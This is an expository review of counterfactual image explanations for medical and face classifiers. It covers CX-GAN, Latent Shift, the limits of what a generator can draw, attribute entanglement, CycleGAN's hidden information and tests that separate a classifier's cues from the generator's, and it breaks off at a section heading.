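For some uses, a classifier's preferences are a disadvantage. Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, want to show all the visible evidence of a disease, whereas a classifier may need only its most distinctive part. Their method, CX-GAN, produces a map M(x) for each diseased image x. Adding the map to the image should give its healthy counterpart:

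x_healthy = x + M(x)

The best version learns the map as part of a CycleGAN. VA-GAN, an earlier method, also learned such a map, but it had no cycle loss, so its output could be any healthy-looking image instead of a healthy version of the same patient.

Zia and colleagues compared the maps with outlines of the diseased areas in chest X-rays showing tuberculosis and brain scans showing tumours. The table gives the overlap as intersection over union (IoU). CAM and Grad-CAM are heatmap methods.

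| Method | Tuberculosis | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 20% | 31% |
| Grad-CAM | 32% | 55% |
| VA-GAN | 29% | 90% |
| CX-GAN | 75% | 91% |

Overlap with the outlines is a sensible measure here, since the aim is to find the disease. CX-GAN's large lead on tuberculosis suggests that it can do this, but some of the numbers are doubtful. The paper also reports the Dice score, another measure of overlap, which equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU) for a single image. With an average IoU of 29%, the average Dice score can therefore be at most 45%, yet the paper reports 54% for VA-GAN. It also states that the threshold for the diseased area was the highest value in each map, which, taken literally, would leave little more than one pixel.

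Another measurement compares how much the translator changed tumours and healthy tissue. CX-GAN scored 0.67 inside the tumours and 0.33 outside, which Zia and colleagues interpret as a large change in the tumour and a small one elsewhere. But the printed formula is 1 minus the average difference between the two images, so an area that didn't change would score 1. If the software used this formula, the researchers' interpretation is wrong. On an index of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the tissue outside the tumours scored 0.75.

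*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, which Murtaza published in May 2026, presents CX-GAN again with the same scores on the same three types of data (the third is a set of artificial images), so it is not an independent replication. The 2023 paper says that its maps explain an image by comparison with a healthy one and are not meant to describe what a classifier uses, but the 2026 paper states that its main objective is to explain "model decisions". Neither paper reports a classifier's output on the translated images, so neither provides evidence that the maps explain a classifier's decisions.

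The 2026 paper retells a story about a classifier that was meant to separate friendly tanks from enemy ones but learned to detect the weather instead, because the friendly tanks were photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one. A translator trained on these photographs and their labels would probably change the sky, which would be a useful warning, but it would make the same change even if the classifier had looked only at the tanks.

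### Candidates and exact features

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* rejects the use of such images to explain a classifier. Conditional generation, which produces an image from a label or another condition, learns from the data and "does not capture the exact features utilized by a classifier". The paper favours Latent Shift, which follows the classifier's gradient. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* adds that even when a method uses the classifier, it can be hard to tell whether an image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned a normal image looks like, or a flaw in the optimisation.

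DeGrave and colleagues argue that translators should reveal a broader range of features than heatmaps, since their training rewards finding every difference between the two sets of images. There is good reason to expect this, because a shortcut predicts the label in the training data, so it must differ between the sets, and a perfect translator would change it. The translated images then show candidate shortcuts, including some that a heatmap can't represent.

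In the training labels for two face classifiers, being male correlated strongly with having a big nose, and the classifiers' outputs were also strongly correlated. But when Latent Shift changed an image to lower one classifier's output, the other's output changed little. A translator trained on the big-nose labels would probably also make faces more masculine, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the nose classifier uses gender.

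The labels for pointy noses and smiles correlated only weakly, but counterfactual images for one classifier strongly affected the output of the other. A translator trained on the pointy-nose labels would have little reason to change the smile, so its images would not lead a viewer to suspect a connection. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* concludes that the classifier itself introduced this relationship. The evidence is suggestive, but all the images came from one VQ-GAN decoder, which may alter the mouth whenever it alters the nose.

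Latent Shift needs the classifier but not its training data, which an outside auditor often can't obtain. A label-trained translator can run without the classifier, but the differences it shows are candidates for the classifier's cues only if the translator learned from the same data, or from data with the same biases. In the COVID-19 datasets, front-to-back X-rays were less common among positive cases than negative ones in Dataset I, but far more common among positive cases in Dataset II. An auditor who trained a translator on Dataset II to explain a classifier trained on Dataset I could therefore get the direction of this cue wrong.

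## Cues the generator cannot draw

All of these methods search latent space for a vector z′ and return the image G(z′). However many steps the search takes, that image lies in the generator's range, the set of images it can produce. If no image in the range contains a chest tube, no counterfactual will contain one, and if every image contains a tube, no edit can remove it.

### A cue that never changes

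Suppose a classifier scores chest X-rays by the formula

s = 0.5a + 2b

and predicts disease when the score is at least 1. Here a is the size of the heart on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if a chest tube is visible and 0 if not. The generator can draw hearts of any size but gives every image the same value of b.

The gradient of the score with respect to the latent vector is 0.5 ∂a/∂z + 2 ∂b/∂z. The second term is zero because b is the same for every z. Replacing the weight 2 with 200 would not change the gradient, so every edit would still alter only the heart, however strongly the classifier relied on the tube.

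The reconstruction gap (original score minus reconstruction score) can expose the loss. The table assumes that the encoder and generator reproduce the heart perfectly.

| Original X-ray | Original score | Reconstruction, always b = 0 | Gap | Reconstruction, always b = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2 |

If the generator never draws tubes, its reconstruction of the X-ray with a tube omits the tube, and the score falls from 2.5 to 0.5. This flips the predicted class before any edit, and a user who compares the edited image only with the reconstruction will not notice.

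If the generator always draws a tube, the same X-ray has no gap. The problem then appears only in X-rays without a tube, so the test needs images with and without the tube. Another warning sign is that the search cannot flip the prediction, because shrinking the heart from 1 to 0 lowers the score only to 2.

The average gap can be close to zero even when the loss is severe. If a generator never draws tubes and 1% of the X-rays have one, the gap is 2 for each of those X-rays, but the average over all the X-rays is only 0.02. Gaps of opposite sign also cancel. If a generator draws a faint smear of a tube (b = 0.5) in every image, the gap is 1 for X-rays with a tube and −1 for those without, so the average is zero if half of the patients have tubes. A plot of all the gaps would show both problems.

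A large gap may arise because the encoder produced a poor latent vector when a better one existed, so the gap doesn't prove that the missing cue lies outside the generator's range. It also doesn't identify the cue.

### What an autoencoder removed from chest X-rays

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured how much the autoencoder in Latent Shift changes a classifier's output when it redraws an X-ray without editing it. They ran their three classifiers on the original and redrawn images, using 500 X-rays for each combination of classifier, finding and label. On average, redrawing lowered the output by 0.12 for X-rays that had the finding and by 0.04 for those that did not. They concluded that the autoencoder seems to remove some of the features that cause high predictions.

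The table gives the average outputs for eight of the 14 pairs of classifier and finding. The last two columns give the average for X-rays with the finding minus the average for those without it.

| Classifier | Finding | With finding: original → redrawn | Without finding: original → redrawn | Difference, original | Difference, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all | Enlarged heart | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
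| XRV-all | Mass | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| XRV-all | Pneumothorax | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Enlarged heart | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Lung opacity | 0.59 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| JF Healthcare | Collapsed lung tissue | 0.47 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| JF Healthcare | Enlarged heart | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
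| JF Healthcare | Fluid around the lung | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The overall averages understate the problem for the JF Healthcare classifier. Its output fell for X-rays with a finding and rose for those without, shrinking the difference between the two groups by 72% over its three findings, compared with 23% for XRV-all over six findings. All three classifiers used the same autoencoder, so the loss depends on the classifier as well as the generator. The JF Healthcare classifier may rely more on detail that the autoencoder removes or react more strongly to the blur. Either way, a Latent Shift video for this classifier starts from an X-ray that has already lost most of what distinguished it from a negative one.

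For pneumothorax, the difference for XRV-all stayed at 0.15. An autoencoder tends to blur details like the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, so this result fits the radiologist's suspicion that the classifier uses something else. The 0.15 is an average, however, and Cohen and colleagues did not report how the difference varied between individual X-rays.

The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds so that 0.5 separates positive from negative predictions. For XRV-all, the average output for enlarged hearts fell from just above this threshold to 0.40. Many explanations of a positive prediction must therefore start from an image that the classifier classifies as negative.

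An autoencoder with more latent coordinates can record more detail, but its edits can be harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues tried different numbers of coordinates, which they call the bottleneck size, while explaining predictions of an enlarged heart. With a large bottleneck, the edits were scattered spots around the heart that did not clearly make it larger or smaller. A smaller bottleneck let the edits control the heart's size, but with a very small one, the reconstructions lost the ribs. They settled on 4,608 coordinates.

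A wider range also lets in more of the faint patterns that make pixel-level changes unreadable. The smallest bottleneck gives smooth changes in the heart but would be useless for a classifier of rib fractures. Cohen and colleagues chose the size by how well the images showed the diseases they were studying, and they warn that the autoencoder may represent other diseases less well. The same may be true of shortcuts such as hospital markers and tubes, since nobody tuned the bottleneck to preserve them.

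Overlap with expert outlines did not help them choose a bottleneck size. They report that explanations from larger bottlenecks overlapped more but looked worse, yet they describe no strong trend in an appendix caption. That comparison used only ten X-rays.

### Objects that a GAN leaves out

Unlike an autoencoder, an ordinary GAN is not trained to reconstruct each image. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presents two ways to find out what a GAN omits and applies them to GANs that generate photographs of churches, bedrooms and other scenes.

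The first compares whole collections of images. A segmentation network labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes, in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. The researchers then compare how many pixels each class covers. To summarise the differences in one number, they compute

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

where μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts per class in the generated and real images, and Σ_g and Σ_t are the covariances of those counts. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs had an FSD of 5.6, which is the level of the sampling noise. The scores for three bedroom generators were 22.6 for StyleGAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 428.4 for WGAN-GP, an older design.

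The class counts are more useful than the total for planning counterfactual images. The Progressive GAN for churches drew too few people, cars and fences. The one for bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. StyleGAN had by far the best score but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

These counts don't show what happens to a particular photograph, so the researchers also tried to reconstruct photographs that contained the missing objects. They had to distinguish failures of the generator from failures of the search, because the usual search for a latent vector could not recover even images that the 15-layer Progressive GAN had generated itself. A poor reconstruction from this search therefore doesn't show that a real photograph is outside the generator's range.

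They solved this with layer inversion, which skips the early layers of the generator:

1. Split the generator into early layers g₁ to gₙ and a later part G_f, so that G(z) = G_f(gₙ(…g₁(z))).
2. Use an encoder to estimate z for the photograph, and run the early layers to get a starting point r₀, which is the input to G_f.
3. Adjust this input, through small changes to the output of each early layer, until G_f produces an image as close as possible to the photograph.

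G_f can produce any image that G can, because G's early layers are just one way of supplying G_f's input. So if G_f cannot draw an object, neither can G. The method reconstructed GAN-generated images almost perfectly, with an accuracy above 99%, so when it fails on a real photograph, the generator is the likely cause.

The test can reveal objects that G cannot draw, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that G can draw the object. G_f can also produce images that G cannot, since the search may supply inputs that the early layers never would. It is also uncertain which part of a photograph causes a failure. The search may drop a fence that the generator could have drawn in a simpler scene if doing so gives a better match overall.

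In the reconstructions, the generator left out objects it could not draw and filled the space with plausible background, rather than producing smudges or distorted shapes. A church with a large human figure in front became a church with nobody there. Sometimes the generator substituted something familiar, as when the bedroom generator redrew a dining table with a white tablecloth to resemble a bed with a white sheet.

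Clean omissions like these are hard for the user of a counterfactual explanation to spot, because the reconstruction looks like a good photograph. The dropped objects aren't always rare. In the church photographs, people are more common than some objects the generator draws, such as fountains. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible explanation is that the discriminator judges images one at a time. Many real churches have no people in front of them, so the discriminator can detect a badly drawn person more easily than a missing one.

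### Devices, text and fine texture

Shortcuts in medical images are often small objects, which have little effect on a generator's training. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) tests its method on pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and on ruler marks in photographs of skin lesions. Other researchers had suspected all three of acting as shortcuts.

Singla and colleagues cite Bau and colleagues as their reason for adding a loss to preserve pacemakers and other hardware in counterfactual X-rays. Their counts directly measure how many of these devices vanished, but they mix two causes. The edit may have removed a pacemaker because the pacemaker affects the classifier's score, or the generator may have been unable to redraw it. Running the detector used for these counts on unedited reconstructions would isolate the second cause.

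Small text is another weak point, even for newer generators. *PRISM* (2025) edits chest X-rays with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and its reconstructions preserve many details but reproduce small text poorly. The classifier's logits hardly changed between the originals and the reconstructions. But they might well change a lot for a classifier like the one DeGrave and colleagues audited, which responded strongly to the letters marking left and right.

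Generators may also draw fine texture poorly. Researchers describe texture by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A smooth sky has low frequencies, and hair or film grain has high ones. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) argues that convolutional generators have a built-in bias against high frequencies. A convolution filter has only a few weights, and these determine its response at every frequency, so training can't adjust each frequency independently. According to the paper's analysis, this restricts high frequencies more than low ones.

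In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz and Liao (2021) examined the generator and the discriminator separately. They found that the way a generator upsamples its feature maps affects which frequencies it favours. None of the remedies they analysed fully removed the mismatch with real images. Earlier work had reported too much high-frequency content in generated images, so a GAN may well draw the wrong texture rather than leave texture out. These studies concern image statistics, so the effect on a given classifier needs to be measured separately.

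Sensor noise is an extreme case. Cohen and colleagues' autoencoder has less than a tenth as many latent coordinates as the X-ray has pixels, too few to record an independent random value for each pixel. Its loss also penalises misplaced grain more than a smooth guess. If a classifier recognises a hospital by its scanner's noise, the reconstruction will probably lose that cue. A GAN could still vary the overall strength of the grain without matching each speck. To test this, a researcher could add grain of known strength to real images and measure how much survives reconstruction.

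Texture probably matters in classifying pathology slides. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) compares classification of original and reconstructed images. With the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score for sorting patches into nine tissue classes fell from 96.3 to 94.4 out of 100, and fine-tuning the autoencoder raised it to 95.7. The score for distinguishing two subtypes of breast cancer fell from 94.9 to 92.9, but that drop is smaller than the variation between test runs.

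More recent results suggest that good autoencoders keep most of the information needed for diagnosis. In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026) trained classifiers on original images and on reconstructions from five autoencoders, using X-rays, CT scans, skin lesions and heart ultrasound. They found no significant overall difference in performance (p = 0.375).

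This is weaker reassurance than it seems. First, there was at least one substantial loss that isn't visible in the overall result. On X-rays with 19 findings, many of them rare, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) fell from 0.263 with the originals to 0.205 with reconstructions from MedVAE, an autoencoder for medical images. Second, and more importantly, the researchers trained a new classifier on the reconstructions. That classifier could learn to use whatever cues survived, while an existing classifier still relies on the cues it learned from the originals. In the example with the heart and the tube, a retrained classifier might do well using the heart alone, but the user would still have no explanation of the original classifier, which relies on the tube.

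The most informative way to test a suspected cue is to compare the gaps for images with and without it. This is possible for pacemakers and chest drains in some X-ray collections, which have labels for them. The comparison avoids the averaging problem with rare objects, but it cannot be used for a cue that nobody has labeled.

### Street scenes, object by object

One remedy is to train the generator with a classifier loss, as StylEx does. Another is to change how the generator represents a scene. Street scenes contain many cars, signs and road markings, and a driving system's decision may depend on any of them. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore used BlobGAN, a GAN that builds an image out of separate objects.

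Their version uses 40 blobs to describe a street scene of 512 by 256 pixels. Blob k has five spatial values φₖ (two for its centre, and one each for scale, aspect ratio and rotation) and a style vector ψₖ for its appearance. The generator places the blobs on a canvas as ellipses and turns the canvas into a photograph. A blob whose scale is zero or less disappears, so the search can add or remove an object by changing one number. The GAN learns without labels which blobs stand for which objects.

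To explain a decision, the method looks for blob values that produce the opposite decision while minimising

Σₖ ‖φₖ − φₖ^q‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ^q‖₁

where q marks the values for the original photograph. Adding up absolute differences favours changing a few blobs over changing all of them slightly. The user can also restrict the search to one car, to the road, or to blobs that are currently invisible.

STEEX, an earlier method for street scenes, keeps the layout of the original image, so it can change a car's appearance but not its position. Zemni and colleagues imitated this restriction by running OCTET with the spatial values fixed. For the decisions to stop or move forward, the restricted version showed that brake lights mattered, and the full version showed that the distance to the car in front did too. The classifier and the generator were the same in both runs, so this shows clearly that a cue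 can be missing from an explanation merely because the method cannot vary it.

In a user study, Zemni and colleagues planted a flaw in a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right by letting cars on the left side of the road affect its decision. Twenty people saw photographs with the classifier's decisions and counterfactual images, and another 20 saw only the photographs and decisions. Afterwards, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side when describing the classifier, compared with none of the second. The first group also predicted the classifier's decisions on new photographs more accurately (70% against 52.5%, p = 0.0028). These results show that the counterfactual images helped, but the study didn't test whether they helped more than heatmaps.

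BlobGAN divides a scene into objects, but it may leave some objects without a blob. It trains with the usual GAN losses, which did little to penalize Bau and colleagues' generators for leaving out people and fences. A distant traffic light would be especially easy to omit because it may cover only a few pixels at this resolution.

OCTET's reconstruction method also makes the gap less informative. It starts from an encoder's estimate and refines the blobs to match the photograph, while also penalising differences in the classifier's internal features. This penalty helps the reconstruction keep the original decision, but as with the classifier loss in StylEx, a faint pattern could do the same without restoring the missing object. A segmentation network not used in the refinement could show whether the object was restored.

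The planted flaw involved cars, which are large, common and easy for this generator to draw. Planting a dependence on a small road sign would be a harder test of whether OCTET can reveal the cues a GAN is most likely to omit.

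## Changes the generator adds by itself

A generator can also add changes that don't affect the classifier, like the wider heart in the example of an X-ray with three numbers.

### Why an older face gains glasses

If older people wear glasses more often than younger people in a GAN's training photographs, the generator tends to place older faces and faces with glasses in the same part of latent space. Let n_a and n_g be the unit vectors along which apparent age and glasses increase fastest. If both attributes vary linearly in latent space, a step of length 1 along n_a makes the face one unit older and adds n_aᵀn_g units of glasses. This product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so with a cosine of 0.6, the face gains 0.6 units of glasses.

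This entanglement of age and glasses comes from the training images, not from the classifier. The same pictures would raise the scores of both a classifier that responds only to age and one that responds only to glasses.

To separate the attributes, a researcher can remove the part of n_a that points along n_g:

ñ_a = n_a − (n_aᵀn_g) n_g

Moving along ñ_a leaves the glasses value unchanged, but a step of length 1 now adds only 0.8 units of age. The correction requires a direction for glasses, so it can't correct for an attribute that nobody has measured.

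### Half a million human ratings

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used this correction and then had people check what it had missed. They wanted to know which attributes cause errors in classifiers of perceived gender. An earlier study had tested commercial classifiers on portraits of members of parliament and found the most errors for women with dark skin. Two classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained themselves showed the same pattern on similar portraits. Their experiment had five steps:

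1. Generate 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2 and pay online workers to rate each one for gender, age, skin colour, hair length, facial hair, make-up and smiling, and for how fake it looks.
2. Fit a linear model of each facial attribute in latent space, and make each direction perpendicular to the directions of the other attributes.
3. Generate 1,000 sets of eight matched faces that combine lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and a male or female appearance.
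4. Have workers rate these 8,000 faces too, and discard the ones that look fake or ambiguous.
5. Use the ratings to predict which faces the classifiers get wrong.

At five ratings per attribute, the workers gave 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, for about $6,200. The researchers avoided labelling the faces with a trained classifier because its biases would have entered the directions. They also treated the workers' ratings, rather than the attributes an edit was meant to produce, as the truth. In one case, the workers saw a man where the edit was meant to produce a woman.

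Before the correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The correction greatly reduced this effect, but longer hair still sometimes gave men a beard. Since the workers had rated facial hair, a logistic regression could account for it:

log odds of an error = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the face has attribute j and 0 if not. The coefficient βⱼ estimates the attribute's effect on errors when the other rated attributes stay the same. If beards make men easier to classify, a simple comparison of long and short hair would include some of that benefit. The regression can separate the two effects as long as enough long-haired men have no beard.

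The estimates differed sharply from those based on the portraits. Skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to hair. Very few of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, and the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, so an effect of hair length could look like an effect of skin colour.

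The raw error rates for the matched faces also showed no consistent effect of skin colour, so this result doesn't depend on the regression alone. But the researchers discovered too late that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, so nobody had rated earrings. A classifier that uses earrings would more easily recognise these faces as women, which could hide an effect of skin colour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hair length affects the classifier's errors, but weaker evidence that skin colour has no effect.

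*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the combination of synthetic faces and human ratings to systems that verify identity by comparing two faces.

### Adding a causal graph

Some attributes occur together because one causes the other. Ageing turns hair grey, so an edit that makes a person older should often change the hair, but an edit that makes the hair grey should not add wrinkles. Correlations alone don't determine which of these changes a generator should make. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) argues more generally that image generators without a causal model reproduce the observed data and not the effects of an intervention.

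Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2022), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, supply the missing information as a graph, such as Young → Gray Hair. Their method, ImageCFGen, estimates from labelled data how strongly each attribute affects the ones its arrows point to. When the user changes an attribute, the method updates the attributes further along the arrows and leaves the rest alone. It then generates

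x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c)

where a holds the photograph's original labels and a_c the updated ones. The encoder E and the generator G both receive the labels as input.

Dash and colleagues used counterfactual edits to test a classifier that predicts whether a celebrity's face is attractive. They measured bias as the share of images whose prediction an edit changed from unattractive to attractive, minus the share it changed the other way. They compared each edited image with a reconstruction of the original, so that encoder errors would not count as bias. Black hair alone gave a bias of 0.02, while black hair with pale skin gave 0.16. Brightening the whole image changed 19% of predictions, but about equally in both directions, so the bias was about 0. The effect of pale skin is therefore probably not due to brightness alone. It could still come from another unlabelled property, such as smoother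 skin, that the generator changes along with skin colour.

The method needs labels for every relevant attribute and a correct causal graph. The graph would omit any shortcut that nobody has thought of. The researchers did not edit gender, because inconsistent social perceptions of it make a graph hard to define. They call the method early work that is not suitable for deployment.

Even with a perfect graph, an edit may not isolate the feature the classifier responds to, which is what a counterfactual explanation is usually meant to identify. If an edit for age correctly turns the hair grey, a higher score shows that ageing affects the classifier, but not whether the classifier responds to the hair or the wrinkles.

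### The same problem in diffusion models

Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model doesn't solve the problem. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion models that receive a list of attributes. To make an edit more visible, such models usually apply guidance. At each step they predict the noise once with the list and once without it, then exaggerate the difference. But the list also contains the attributes that should stay the same, so guidance exaggerates those too.

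In one example, requesting a smile also made the person look older and added glasses. The list of attributes contained only smiling, gender and youth, so the glasses probably came with the older appearance, as they would in a GAN.

Xia and colleagues also edited the sex of patients in chest X-rays and measured how much more easily a classifier then recognised attributes that should not have changed. Its AUC for these attributes rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and by 9.0 points with an older method based on a VAE, whose training used attribute predictors in much the same way as a classifier loss. The rise was only 0.6 points when the researchers used one guidance weight for the attributes to be changed and another for those to be kept. Like the causal graph, this remedy requires someone to name the attributes first.

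### Tumours that appear and disappear

A translator can add or remove a feature because that feature is more common in one set of training images than in the other. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* with two types of brain MRI, Flair and T1. Both show the same brain with different contrast, so translating a Flair image into a T1 image should leave any tumour in place.

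The adversarial loss, however, rewards a translator for matching the T1 images as a whole. If half of the Flair images contain tumours but 80% of the T1 images do, the translator has to add tumours to at least 60% of the healthy brains to match that share. If none of the T1 images contain tumours, it has to remove every tumour.

The researchers used 1,700 image slices from a synthetic MRI dataset, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumours in the T1 training images from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. At each step they trained three translators, for a total of 33:

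- **CycleGAN** trained on unpaired images. Its Flair images always had tumours in half of the cases, whatever the share in the T1 images.
- **A conditional GAN** trained on matching pairs, and its discriminator saw both images of each pair.
- **A plain network** also trained on matching pairs, but its only loss was the absolute pixel difference (L1) from the correct T1 image.

A separate classifier with 80% accuracy then labelled each translated test image as containing a tumour or not. For CycleGAN, the share of images with a detected tumour rose as tumours became more common in the T1 training images. The conditional GAN gave steadier results, although its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours. The L1 network was the least affected, and it failed mainly when it was trained on images without tumours and then used to translate images that contained them.

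The classifier's errors can't easily explain the trend for CycleGAN, since the same classifier was used for all the translators. It sometimes classified all 33 translations of an image correctly although the tumour visibly shrank or grew, so its counts may understate the problem. The comparison between losses is less clear, because only CycleGAN was trained on two collections with different shares of tumours.

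The same pressure acts on a translator that produces counterfactual images. Suppose 30% of X-rays with an enlarged heart show a pacemaker, compared with 5% of normal ones. To match the first group, the translator has to add a pacemaker to at least 25 of every 100 normal X-rays. If the classifier ignores pacemakers, a classifier loss doesn't prevent this, because adding them doesn't change the score.

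*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, suggests adding a reconstruction loss for regions that experts have annotated. Singla and colleagues used a similar loss for the heart and lungs. Such a loss protects only the structures that someone has marked.

### Information hidden in a map

CycleGAN's cycle loss, which penalises differences between the original image and a second translator's reconstruction of it, can fail to prevent such changes. The first translator can remove a tumour but store the information needed to restore it in a pattern too faint for people to see. The second translator can then put the tumour back in the right place, which keeps the loss low.

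*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes two translators trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. F turned photographs into maps, and G turned maps back into photographs. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet G restored every dot. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so G could not have worked out the dots from the visible map alone.

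To find where the information was, the researchers added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the restored photograph almost as much as possible. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had much less effect, so most of the information was in fine, low-contrast detail.

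They then searched for small changes to a map that would make G produce a photograph of their choice. An almost invisible change was enough for virtually any map and any photograph. The cycle loss has nearly the same form as the objective for this adversarial attack on G, so training rewards F for producing patterns to which G is sensitive. Training also makes G more sensitive, since the change needed for a successful attack shrank as training went on.

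Faint patterns from a translator can also affect a network outside the CycleGAN. In *DSA-CycleGAN*, Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) translated images of kidney tissue from one stain to another, then used a network trained on the second stain to outline the glomeruli, the kidney's filters. The translations looked realistic, but for one difficult stain the network's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect outlines, was only 0.64. Adding random noise during CycleGAN training disrupts hidden information, and it raised the score to 0.67.

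Nisar and colleagues raised it further, to 0.69, with a loss that compares a segmentation network's internal activations on real and translated images. This suggests that hidden patterns had caused some of the errors. However, the new loss could also reward patterns that suit segmentation networks, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the original noise the loss removed.

### How a classifier loss could reward a faint pattern

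Chu and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever one network's output passes through another to calculate a loss. Training a generator with a classifier loss is one such case, because the generator learns from the same pixel gradient used to make adversarial examples.

Suppose a classifier gives a 256 by 256 pixel X-ray a logit of −2 for pneumonia, and the translator must change the image to make the logit positive. The numbers are invented, and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

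| Change to the image | Average pixel change | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Visible clouding, 0.2 over a tenth of the image | 0.02 | +0.4 |
| Faint pattern, 0.004 at every pixel | 0.004 | +2.6 |

If the average absolute gradient is 0.01, the faint pattern raises the logit by 65,536 × 0.004 × 0.01 ≈ 2.6. A pixel loss also penalises the pattern only a fifth as much as the clouding.

The translator may still add the clouding, because the discriminator compares its output with real pneumonia X-rays. The clouding then adds 0.4 to the original logit of −2 and the faint pattern adds 2.6, so the final logit is 1 and the prediction flips. A viewer would see only the clouding and conclude that it changed the prediction. Without the faint pattern, the logit would be −1.6 and the prediction would stay the same.

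The comparison with CycleGAN is imperfect. CycleGAN trains both translators together, so G can become more sensitive to the patterns that F produces, whereas the classifier under study stays fixed. Ordinary classifiers are already sensitive to faint patterns, however. The discriminator may also detect the pattern and penalise it, although the CycleGAN that Chu and colleagues trained had a discriminator too. Whether the classifier loss outweighs the discriminator's penalty probably depends on how strongly training weights each.

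### The evidence so far

As of 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested whether a GAN trained with a classifier loss hides such patterns in its counterfactual images. The closest evidence comes from methods that search for each counterfactual image separately.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) checked whether a second classifier agreed with the changed predictions, because a pattern that exploits one network's weaknesses should often fail on another. The table gives the results for photographs of faces. The last column covers only the images that changed the first classifier's prediction.

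| Method | First classifier's prediction changed | Second classifier agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the pixels | 96% | 83% |
| Gradient guided by an autoencoder | 81% | 33% |
| Invertible generator | 99% | 90% |

The second classifier rejected two-thirds of the images from the method guided by an autoencoder, so using a generative model in the search doesn't guarantee a change that other networks recognise. This result may not apply to StylEx or to translators, because the autoencoder only guided the search and did not draw the final image. The second classifier accepted 83% of the images from the pixel method, perhaps because some faint patterns affect both networks. Hvilshøj and colleagues describe that method's changes as unrealistic, so acceptance by a second classifier doesn't show that a change is realistic.

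The REVISE images that Zaher and colleagues judged to be adversarial examples are closer to this case, because a GAN generated them. They make it more plausible that training a GAN with a classifier loss could have the same result.

Newer methods try to avoid changing the prediction through edits the viewer cannot see. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) filters the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) prunes the adversarial part of the gradient and restricts the edit to a region selected by a heatmap. Neither paper measures how often the older GAN methods made such invisible edits.

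## Tests that separate the classifier's cues from the generator's

A counterfactual image can omit a cue that the classifier uses or show a change that the classifier ignores, and the usual measurements detect neither error. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), earlier evaluations mostly measured how little the image changed and how realistic it was. A counterfactual X-ray with a slightly wider heart and no chest tube could score well on both measures, even if the classifier relied on the tube and ignored the heart.

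### Randomising the classifier

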